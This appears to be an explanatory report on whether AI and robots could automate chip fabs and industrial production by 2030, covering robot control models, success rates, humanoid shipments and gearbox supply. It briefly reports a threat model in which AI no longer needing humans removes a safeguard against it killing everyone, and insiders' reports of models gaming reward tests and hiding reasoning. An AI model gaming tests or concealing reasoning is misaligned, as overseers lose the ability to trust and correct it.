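# Could AI and robots automate chip-making and industrial production by 2030, and what would societies have to permit?

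## What would count as automated production by 2030

Automated production is the making of physical goods by machines that need little or no human labour. Factories have moved towards it for more than half a century. Over five million industrial robots now work in them, the highest total on record, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most repeat motions that engineers worked out beforehand. People still install, feed and repair them, and run the mines, power stations and building sites that factories depend on. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence could take over this work too, and that physical output could then double about once a year. Whether any of this could happen by the end of 2030 depends on both engineering and what societies permit.

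AI that can only think needs people to run the factories that make its chips and to maintain the grid that powers it. AI that also controlled the machines for making chips, power stations and more machines would not need them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that production has been held back throughout history because firms can buy more tools but can't manufacture more workers. He also expects a shift in power. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, and a government that needed neither taxpayers nor soldiers would have less reason to answer to its citizens. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, is concerned about human survival. She points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems that killed everyone today would lose the power and hardware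 they run on, a safeguard that would disappear once AI could manage without people.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Wikipedia's definition requires human-level ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. Cotra tries to avoid the term, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she described venture capitalists who are ready to call a model like GPT-5 AGI. Here, AGI means AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. Remote work, as in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, is anything a person could do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. AGI in this sense doesn't need a body, and whether it could also run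 a crane or a robot arm is an open question.

Transformative AI is any AI, whatever its design, that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra has suggested that the change could be even larger, telling Wiblin that the world of 2050 might differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

In an industrial explosion, the growth of physical production accelerates once machines can build more machines without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides it into three stages. First, AI makes human manual workers more productive by directing them, for example through cameras and earpieces. Robots then replace those workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Much later, very small machines take over, because small things are quicker to build than large ones. Forethought expects the industrial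 explosion to start after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and to proceed more slowly. Office work produces far more data for AI to learn from than manual work does. Software is also easier to copy. A developer can run millions of copies of a newly trained model at once, whereas manufacturing millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

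Social permission is the consent, in law, politics and custom, that a technology needs in order to spread, even if it works. A planning authority gives or withholds this consent when it rules on a new power line, and workers do so when they accept or resist the machines they work beside.

### Four milestones

Forecasts of explosive growth and news about unmanned factories tend to concern quite different achievements, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

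*Few-person plants* already exist. Some factories run with nobody inside, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. But robots have so far taken over only high-volume, low-variety work, because engineers must plan each motion, which costs several times as much as the robot arm. An unstaffed factory therefore shows only that one product suits automation. People elsewhere still design the production line, make its equipment and come to repair it when it breaks.

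*Workerless chip and robot factories* would be a larger step, because AI systems need chips and robots to do more work. Routine production would have to run without people, though technicians might still install and repair equipment, which is harder to automate because breakdowns differ from one another. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could run a fab, a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, guesses that machines already do most of the routine work in fabs and that people stay because someone with very specific knowledge must fix the machines, though he adds that he does not know the industry well. If he is right, fabs are closer to this milestone than the size of their workforce suggests, and reaching it would change less than one might expect. *Humanoid robots are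 coming*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble others like itself in less than two years. That would automate only assembly, and the motors, batteries and chips would still come from factories that employ many people.

*Fast industrial doubling* means that a country's total industrial output doubles within a year or two while its industrial workforce does not grow. An example would be a country that made twice as much steel, machinery and electricity in 2030 as in 2028 with the same number of workers. Output is measured in physical quantities because prices would fall so far in such a boom that gross domestic product would be misleading. Two kinds of growth could be mistaken for this milestone. One is rapid growth from a tiny base. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* forecasts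 that shipments of Chinese humanoid robots (robots with a roughly human body plan) will rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, which would more than triple a very small industry but barely affect national output. The other is a one-off gain. Forethought roughly estimates that AI direction could make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Together, those gains would raise output about sixfold with no additional workers or new robots, but the growth would then stop. A single doubling would satisfy the definition, but only repeated doublings would point to machines that reproduce themselves.

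*Self-sufficient AI* is the most demanding of the four. Cotra defined it in January 2026 as AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, which together could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died.

These milestones could be reached in different orders. Industrial output could double every year without being self-sufficient, with a few thousand people still doing the jobs robots could not. Binder argues that if humans had to handle one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Conversely, a modest AI population with its own small industrial base might maintain and copy itself for decades without matching a national economy.

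"By 2030" means by 31 December 2030. Announcements, prototypes and half-built plants do not count. A doubling that takes two years would have to begin by the end of 2028 to finish in time.

### Cotra's test

Cotra's thought experiment, in which everyone is dead, shows how much work automated production would include. The AI systems would first have to keep themselves running, which means repairing and eventually replacing power stations, cables, cooling equipment and buildings. They might at first make more copies of themselves with little effort, by rewriting software so that more AI fits on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on them, and build data centres and power stations. Growth over many years would exhaust some materials and heat or pollute the surroundings, so the systems would also need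 new science. The definition does not require robots of the kind people now imagine. Cotra thinks very capable AI might instead develop small, partly biological machines that replicate, which Lee thinks could take decades.

Cotra's definition requires deployment as well as capability. Suppose that AI could run and repair power stations through robots, but utilities kept their human crews and never bought the robots. If the crews died, the AI might not be able to build robots to replace them before the grid failed, so it would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this requirement a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as they can, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She writes that people who expect longer delays have a real disagreement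 with her about the future.

Lee disagrees. Six years before their conversation, he reported on Starship, a company whose small robots delivered lunches around a university campus and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The robots worked and the company has grown a great deal, but they are still not everywhere, which he suspects is because of repair costs and thin margins. Cotra could answer that a chip plant earns far more than a lunch delivery, and that AI companies could buy suppliers who automate too slowly. But her estimate of a couple of years is for a fast-moving industry, and it looks most optimistic for the quartz mines and electricity grids that her test also includes.

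Nobody can run the experiment, and Cotra foresees a period in which observers argue over whether the last few humans are replaceable. A more practical measure is the number of people needed to keep AI running. Cotra guesses that it is tens of millions today and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. She can imagine it dropping to thousands. Lee doubts that, because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be at the mine. They also disagree about timing. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

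### AI and robots in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems could carry out long software and research tasks, with people setting the goals and checking the results. Binder wrote in August that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a company-reported score of 69.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierSWE v2, a software-engineering test. Unreleased systems could do more. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, produced with help from a research version of Claude. Communities that use Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, said they had verified it, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

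Supervision remained necessary for reasons beyond competence. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between what the models can do and what people can control. Their worries, summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, included models learning to game the tests that reward them and increasingly concealing their reasoning. Those are serious faults in a system meant to run a chip plant unattended. Binder judged in August that AI was not close to AGI, partly because he had tried and failed to automate his own job. His attempt is a fair test of the definition, though it is one man's experience with models that have since been replaced.

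Physical work lagged well behind. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's Astra model, given a robot arm and a video feed, could teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Yet more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, data collection or research. Doing a task hundreds of times a day for years is much harder than doing it once. City News Service describes one of the better factory cases, a Chinese bearing plant where 15 humanoids load parts at 15 workstations with a success rate just above 98%. Each load takes them 35 to 40 seconds, against about 15 for a skilled worker. At that pace, a 2% failure rate would mean roughly two failures an hour at every station that someone has to fix. The robots logged around 1,000 hours in a year. Even if that figure is per robot, each was idle for nearly nine-tenths of the year.

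Carmakers were at an earlier stage. *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers* (Potter) reports that humanoids at Volvo's Ghent plant were still learning to place components in two fixtures, and that the company aimed to use them in production by mid-2027. City News Service puts welding, painting and wiring by humanoids at least eight years off, or 2034 at the earliest, but doesn't name who made the forecast. That date applies to humanoids more than to automation in general, since fixed robot arms can already weld.

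### The chain behind the claim

Fast growth by 2030 depends on several conditions all being met. AI must control machines reliably, even when something unexpected happens. Manufacturers must build millions of robots. Fabs must supply chips for the robots and the AI that directs them, while demand from AI companies is, as Cotra notes, already straining the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. All of this requires buildings and electricity. The owners of the new machines must then invest most of the output in more machines, or growth will settle at a slower rate.

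The milestones depend on different parts of this chain. A few-person plant needs little beyond good control of its own machines, while self-sufficient AI needs every physical link at once. How much one weak link would matter is disputed. The economists Jones and Tonetti project that automation will raise output in 2040 by only 4% above what it would otherwise be, because the tasks people still do will hold back everything else. They call their numbers very preliminary. Binder would reply that released workers can move into those remaining tasks, but he assumes that AGI has arrived, while Jones and Tonetti extrapolate gradual automation.

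Consent affects every stage, including the AI itself. Exame reports that OpenAI postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model to gain time to meet its own safety criteria. Binder thinks refusal would only delay an industrial explosion, because the profits would be enormous and some state or country would eventually allow it. He considers a few years of slow adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive. But the deadline is just over four years away, so a delay of a few years would take up most of the remaining time.

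## Whether AI that can do office work can also run machines

An AI system that could do every remote job would produce nothing physical until it could also move steel, fit parts together and mend pumps. Binder, a physicist by training and a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects such a system to learn this work fairly quickly, provided somebody builds the robots. He bases this on the skills that remote work already demands and on what robots can do when a person controls them from a distance.

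### From remote work to machines

Remote work can include driving cars, directing air traffic and performing surgery. To match people at these jobs, an AI would have to judge distances, predict how objects will move, react in real time and keep learning on the job. Binder points out that a person with these skills who takes the controls of an unfamiliar machine is passable within hours and proficient within months. An AI with the same skills should be able to do the same. He accepts that a system could in principle be excellent at programming but very bad at operating a crane, but he doesn't think AI is developing that way.

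AI that can do all remote work can also run machines, almost by definition. This is less certain for the systems likely to come first. Current AI is strongest at software and research, and it could take over most office jobs while still reacting too slowly to drive a forklift.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes trials in which researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to eight robot set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid, without training it for any of the robots or tasks. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one arm, completed 9 of 23 navigation and search tasks on a wheeled robot, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. When one arm of a two-armed robot was holding a flower and its wrist camera could not see the mouth of the vase, Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could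 see it, then put the flower in. Human operators rarely do this because they watch the scene with their own eyes, so a model that only copied operators would have had little chance to learn it.

Astra needed help from people, though. With one pair of robot hands, it failed all three grasps it tried, then succeeded in all three after someone wrote grasping instructions for it. It was also extremely slow. A single manipulation trial on the humanoid took over an hour, and Astra spent about 90% of each run deliberating. In a simulated kitchen that kept running while the model worked, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but did so about 90 seconds later, when the egg had already charred.

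Binder's other premise is that suitable robot bodies already exist. If a person can steer a robot through a task by teleoperation, the arms and grippers are good enough and only the control is missing. Remote operators have used NEO, a humanoid made by 1X, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. Binder treats such demonstrations as a lower bound on what the hardware can do, since clumsy controls limit its performance. But nearly all of them involve light household or tabletop work, with few tools and little force. They are good evidence that robots could pack boxes and fit small parts, but poor evidence that they could dig trenches or free a rusted bolt. Binder isn't sure how much the lack of heavier work reflects a real limitation rather than researchers' interests, but he notes that industrial arms already lift up to 2,300 kg.

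### The tasks an industrial economy needs

Many of the jobs people mention when they doubt automation, such as nursing and teaching, are not needed to build more machines. Binder tried to measure which work is needed. He started from the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and replaced human labour with the chips and robots that would do the same work. In the resulting economy, consumer goods and most services almost disappear, while construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate. He then used O*NET, a US database of occupations, to break the remaining jobs into detailed work activities, and weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it.

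| Kind of task | Share of labour | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | Over half | Software |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and AI control on the same machine |
| Perception, such as reading a gauge | 8% | Fixed instruments, or drones that carry sensors |
| Manual work in factories | About 17% | Robot arms, grippers and wheeled carriers |
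| Manual work in the field | About 11% | Mobile machines built for rough sites |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Somewhat humanoid robots, and equipment redesigned for them |

The last three rows divide the 33% of labour that requires movement and dexterity. Half of that labour is factory work, 32% is field work and 18% is installation and repair.

The occupations and worker numbers come from official data, but Binder decided which tasks belonged in which category. He also sorted the manual work by occupation, so an hour that a machine operator spends fixing a jam counts as factory work. He calls these classes approximate. He says he has not graded construction tasks one by one. He estimates that a few per cent of tasks would be beyond today's robots, even with AGI in control, but he calls this a guess.

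The percentages measure time spent, not difficulty. A plant that automated 97% of its labour would still stop if nobody could do the other 3%. The breakdown is therefore much better evidence that an automated economy might employ few people than that it could employ none.

Machines already do some of the easier categories of work without AGI. Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten American cities, and mining companies use self-driving haul trucks from Komatsu and Caterpillar. Waymo expands slowly because it has to map each new city and adapt its software. Binder thinks a more intelligent system would not need to do this. For perception, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that reads dials, digital displays, linear scales, rulers and thermometers. Google tested it on ten types of instrument. The evidence is thinnest for the manual third, which most robotics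 research now focuses on.

### How AI controls a robot

Large AI models respond too slowly to steer a moving arm, so robotics companies pair a slow model with a fast one. The slow model examines the scene and chooses the next step, such as opening a fridge door. The fast one converts that step into movements. Engineers call the combined system a vision-language-action model because it takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Gemini Robotics, from Google, and Helix, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, both combine high-level reasoning with fast control.

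*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robotics start-up Physical Intelligence does this. A planning model issues a short instruction, and a second model generates pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The pictures show details that words leave out, such as how to grip the handle. The fast model combines the pictures with views from up to four cameras and the positions of the robot's joints, and predicts the next 50 movements, which take most of the company's robots one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the model predicts again, so it can correct its course two or three times a second.

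The model learns mainly by predicting what people did when they teleoperated a robot through a task many times. Developers used to keep only the best examples, because a model that learns from good and bad ones tends to average them. Ai and colleagues added failed attempts, earlier models' practice runs and videos of people working, and labelled the robot attempts for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot works, they prompt the model for a fast, top-quality attempt with no mistakes. In a laundry-folding experiment, the model trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added poorer examples, while the one trained without labels could get worse. If this carries over to factories, failed attempts would become useful training data, and robots could improve as more of them are put into use.

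The variety of the data mattered more than its quantity. Removing the most varied fifth hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks far more than removing a random fifth. Recording a million repetitions of one job may therefore help a company less than it hopes.

Robots can also learn by trial and error. Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that human corrections and practice together more than doubled an earlier model's output on some of the hardest tasks and could halve its failure rate.

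Simulation makes practice much easier, since a virtual arm can fail thousands of times without damaging anything. But simulators reproduce contact and soft materials imperfectly, and they can understate the consequences of failure. In one simulated test, Astra's success rate roughly tripled when researchers allowed it up to ten times as many steps. It had far less opportunity to retry on real robots, where a gripper that touched the table could trigger a safety stop, and an overheated torso ended both attempts by one robot to collect flowers. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, simulations have so far predicted real results for short tabletop tasks but not for long household ones.

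The same simulated test gives a rough measure of how much a slow supervisor helps. An older Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, succeeded in about 7% of attempts on its own. When Astra set goals but did not check the movements, the rate was about 6%. It rose to 26% when Astra reviewed the proposed movements four at a time, and to 54% when Astra had also studied examples of the tasks. That last gain required almost seven times as much computation. General intelligence does seem to improve physical control, but few factories would pay for that much computation to place a part.

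### Success rates in 2026

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, and 60–80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. In some of the tests, it had to follow sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer on request alone, and needed a person to talk it through the steps. The researchers then used those spoken instructions to train a planner that could guide the robot without help. They caution that the training data is so large and varied that it is hard to be certain which tasks are new.

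One of their experiments bears on Binder's claim that control is what is missing. They asked π0.7 to fold a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms that it had never used for laundry. Ten expert teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours' experience, also tried this for the first time. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts and the people in 80.6%. The model's result is impressive, but skilled humans also failed about one time in five with the same arms, so better AI might not have been enough to remove those failures, though practice might have been.

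Robots' ability to handle objects has improved quickly. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of manipulation tasks that he believed were beyond current robots. By December, Physical Intelligence had solved several of them after extra training on those tasks. By April 2026, its model π0.7 could do two of the solved tasks, making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out, without that extra training. Holson has since published a harder list, which no robot had completed when Binder wrote.

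Google's results are more uneven. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system that can control a walking humanoid and carry out tasks lasting several minutes, but still needs to move faster. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's success rates for picking things up as 76.3% from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. Repair work routinely involves bending down to the floor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that a smaller version was adapted to two robots new to it. After a few hours of training per task, it succeeded 53.3% of the time on one and 75.6% on the other, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for its predecessor. The company lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as remaining weaknesses. These figures date from July, and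 the bibliography of *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes Google's November announcement of a faster robotics model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

Commercial sites provide a harder test than laboratories. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 ran a laundry-folding robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners without human help 92% of the time, and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If a person had to take over for the other 8%, each robot would need about five minutes of help an hour. One remote supervisor could then look after at most twelve robots, and only if no two needed help at once. That would save a laundry a great deal of labour, but a plant run this way would still need staff.

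### Hands and touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous no matter how much video they learn from. The skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond to pressure, stretch and vibration. People use signals from these receptors to notice that a glass is slipping or a screw has caught its thread. Cameras do not record these signals, so in his view the training data lack the information that dexterity depends on.

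Robots may not need a sense of touch exactly like a person's. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's conversation, compared the problem to self-driving cars, which use radar and lasers to make up for the weaknesses of their cameras. A gripper might likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared. Cotra suspects that poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do. Lee emphasizes the hand more, because picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

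Binder answers Brooks by pointing to people who manage without normal hands. A split-hook prosthesis has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and gives almost no sense of touch, yet its users farm, weld and do construction work. People with anaesthetised fingertips fumble fast movements and grip too hard, but they can still lift a brimming glass without spilling it. Human intelligence evidently makes up for a lot of missing sensation. But these people have a lifetime's experience of handling objects and still have feeling in the rest of the arm. They also tend to be slower, which may be acceptable on a farm but not on a production line.

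His stronger point is that factories can change the task. Engineers bolt a welding torch to the machine's arm, so it doesn't need fingers to hold one. Automatic screwdriving stations detect a crossed thread from changes in the turning force, which gives them a crude sense of touch where they need it. Designers can also add pins that guide parts into position and connectors that machines can join.

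Google's results give this approach some support. With a five-fingered hand, Gemini Robotics 2 removed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. It tied a bin bag in 44% and closed a ziplock bag in 40%. eesel AI's article *Gemini Robotics 2* says installing the bulb is harder because the robot has to keep it aligned while turning it. It also reports that a simple two-fingered gripper achieved 89.6% on precise insertion. The gripper and the hand did different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a humanlike hand is not the quickest route to reliable factory work.

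Redesign works best in new plants. Older machines have connectors behind flanges and fasteners inside cabinets, where workers can't see and have to go by feel. Binder concedes that today's grippers have almost no tactile sense and that automation may lag longest in such work. Much of it is repair. Repair takes up a small share of labour, but every plant depends on it.

### Wire harnesses

A wire harness is the bundle of cables that carries power and signals around a car or another machine. Assembling one is among the clearest examples of factory work that has proved hard to automate. Machines already cut and splice the wires, strip the insulation, crimp on the metal ends and apply tape, but people still do most of the assembly, and no machine lays out an entire harness.

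Cables are hard for robots to handle because they have no fixed shape. Pushing one end moves the rest in ways that are hard to predict, and a clamped wire may spring out when the next one goes in. Wire harnesses also come in so many variants that each is nearly unique, so a manufacturer can rarely spread the cost of a dedicated machine over a long run. Cheap labour has made the investment even less attractive.

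AI could help with the variety, because a robot that understood a new wiring plan would not need an engineer to program every movement. Binder also thinks that models trained on video are becoming good at predicting how floppy things move. In laboratories, robots are beginning to route single wires into clamps. π0.7 can fold laundry with arms it has never used for folding, which is somewhat encouraging. But an error of a centimetre, which hardly matters when folding a shirt, would stop a connector from clicking into place.

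Small error rates also accumulate. If a robot inserted connectors with the 89.6% success rate of Google's gripper, and each attempt were independent, it would complete ten in a row only about a third of the time, compared with 99% of the time at a 99.9% success rate. The robot could try again after a failed attempt, but only if it could tell that the connector was loose.

Alternatively, designers could change the product by dividing a wiring harness into short modules, routing cables where a machine can reach them and using connectors that align themselves. Carmakers would have to alter vehicles as well as factories, and cars already on the road would keep their old wiring. Harnesses are a minor obstacle for an economy that still has workers, because people leaving other jobs could assemble them. A robot factory with no workers would have more difficulty avoiding the problem, since robots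 also contain many cables.

### Months of paid work

Developers usually report the share of attempts that succeed. A factory manager also needs to know how long a robot runs between failures, and a robot with a high success rate can still fail often. A robot that packed 165 items an hour, 99% of them correctly, would fail about every 36 minutes. At 99.9%, it would fail about every six hours, or at least once in a typical shift.

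Binder considers 99.9% good enough if the AI can recognise an exception and deal with it. Ordinary software could run the arms, with a powerful model taking over only when something went wrong. But current systems are weak at recognising trouble. In one simulated task, Astra concluded from its camera view that it had hung a mug on a peg, but it had not checked that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. Google says that its newest reasoning model can spot spills, slips and misaligned parts from live video. If it can do this reliably in factories, that would help unattended production more than a slightly higher score on a folding test.

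Some robots have run for longer than a demonstration. Physical Intelligence had one make espresso for an entire day and another fold laundry in an unfamiliar home for hours without interruption. Its newer models have also produced more in paid work than earlier versions. Even so, a customer that Physical Intelligence quoted in February 2026 still had a team intervening remotely, and praised the latest model partly because it made that team's work less tiring.

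A day is also too short to reveal wear. During the Astra trials, the finger joints of one robot hand stalled under load, and the hand reached 62°C before the model stopped the attempt. Lee imagines a robot that works well for a week until a motor in its elbow grinds down and it has to go back to the factory. He points out that a human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions. Better AI might handle a worn joint more gently, but the joint would still keep wearing down.

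He uses self-driving cars to judge how long the last improvements take. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and observers thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, but the date proved very hard to predict. Factories are simpler than streets, and a dropped part matters less than a crash, so robots may become reliable enough sooner. But manufacturers can learn how a machine ages only by using it. A manufacturer that wanted three years of operating records before replacing a night shift with robots at the end of 2030 would need those robots at work by the end of 2027.

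## How fast robots could be manufactured

Robot makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 between July and September, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), which uses data from the market research firm Counterpoint. Counterpoint estimated that they shipped about 16,000 in all of 2025 (Gizmochina, 2026). If makers ship another 12,000 in the last quarter, the 2026 total will reach 50,000, roughly three times the 2025 figure. At that rate, shipments would double about every seven months. But the industry is still tiny compared with carmaking, which produces about 90 million vehicles a year.

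### Shipments and targets

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary. Omdia, another research firm, put the 2025 total at about 13,000, including 5,168 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTECH, all Chinese companies, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). A person with knowledge of Unitree's business told the South China Morning Post (2026) that the company had shipped more than 5,500. Estimates for Tesla differ more, with Omdia counting 150 robots and Counterpoint giving it around 5% of the market, or about 800. Chinese makers dominate in all the counts. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm, put their share at over 97% in the first half of 2026, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

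The main Chinese makers have been expanding at least as fast as they planned. UBTECH raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, a model for car and electronics factories, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. AgiBot told Global Times that it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Tesla, by contrast, had promised 10,000 robots for 2025. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* notes, with some scepticism, that Tesla now talks of converting a car production line to make a million of its Optimus humanoids a year. Figure and 1X have opened factories with capacity for about 10,000 robots a year and plan to reach 100,000 within a few years. These capacities assume that everything works and that buyers want the robots, and Omdia estimates that Figure shipped only 150 in 2025.

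Few customers buy humanoids for industrial work yet. In the first half of 2026, 13% of humanoid shipments went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in total, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and other public places, while factories and warehouses were still running trials. Smart Analytics Global says that over 70% of shipments had industrial or commercial uses, but the commercial category may well include robots that greet visitors at theme parks.

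Unitree's growth also seems to be getting more expensive. Its revenue rose 56% in the first nine months of 2026, but profit before one-off items fell 19%, according to Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026). Companies have little reason to build factories for millions of humanoids until the robots can do more of the work that factory owners would pay for.

### If demand suddenly rose

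*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how quickly manufacturers could increase production if robots became able to do most manual work. Demand would then be almost unlimited, and money would no longer be a constraint. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, and they leave out any help robots might give in building more robots.

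Denain and Rivière first looked at past surges in demand. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it, so the yearly growth factor became about 2.2 times as large. For Soviet tanks, it became about 1.4 times as large. When they applied that range of increases to mature kinds of robot (arms, wheeled robots and drones), they got doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

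Robot arms matter most for factories, but their production has been growing slowest. Manufacturers made about 570,000 in 2025, and at the recent growth rate annual production would take eight years to double. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, the same calculation for arms alone gives a doubling time of roughly 10 to 20 months. Factories would then be making between 2 and 8 million arms a year by the end of 2030.

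Wartime production may be a poor guide to how fast robot production could grow, and it's hard to know whether it overstates or understates the rate. Robots that could replace most manual labour would attract far more money than tanks did, but wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products. Urgent demand also doesn't always produce explosive growth. World production of the small, remotely piloted drones used in Ukraine grew 11% a year before the war and 32% a year after it began.

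Humanoid production starts from a much smaller base. Denain and Rivière assume that its doubling time lengthens from six months to nine, which would bring production to about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were on course for that, at an annual rate of 64,000. Three years of wartime acceleration would then raise production to between 10 and 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. But this calculation leaves out the time needed to build the factories and make the parts.

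A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of full production before the end of 2030.

Denain and Rivière base their estimate of how many factories would be needed on RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics. It makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, against a target of 10,000. They assume that such a plant could realistically make 6,000 a year, which is about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require around 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers,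 and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

The staffing estimate looks low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at the same ratio of workers to robots, making 10 million humanoids a year would take nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot, which is reasonable, but nobody has run a humanoid factory on that scale. Needing 800,000 workers would probably not stop a large country that badly wanted robots, but production would still be far from fully automated.

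### The gearbox problem

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, far more than a few million humanoids would use. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes between a motor and a joint. A small motor spins fast but has little turning force, so a reducer lowers the speed and increases the force enough to lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

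Denain and Rivière count six planetary reducers per humanoid, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, for joints such as the elbows. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year. That is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, but only if none of the reducers go to their existing customers.

Reducer production should be much easier to expand than computer chip production. Reducers need to be accurate to within micrometres, but their makers don't need clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect production to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand, which would be enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand does jump, they think production could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

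The higher range is the number of humanoids for which there would be enough reducers, not a forecast of robot production. Suppliers of other parts would have to expand too. The world currently makes enough torque sensors, which measure turning force in a joint, for 1.25 million humanoids, so output would have to grow between 4 and 12 times. Better hands would also use more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised moving parts) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say that widespread use of such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. The same supply would then be enough for only about 2 to 5 million humanoids. Robots could do simple warehouse work without such hands, but might need them for fiddlier factory jobs.

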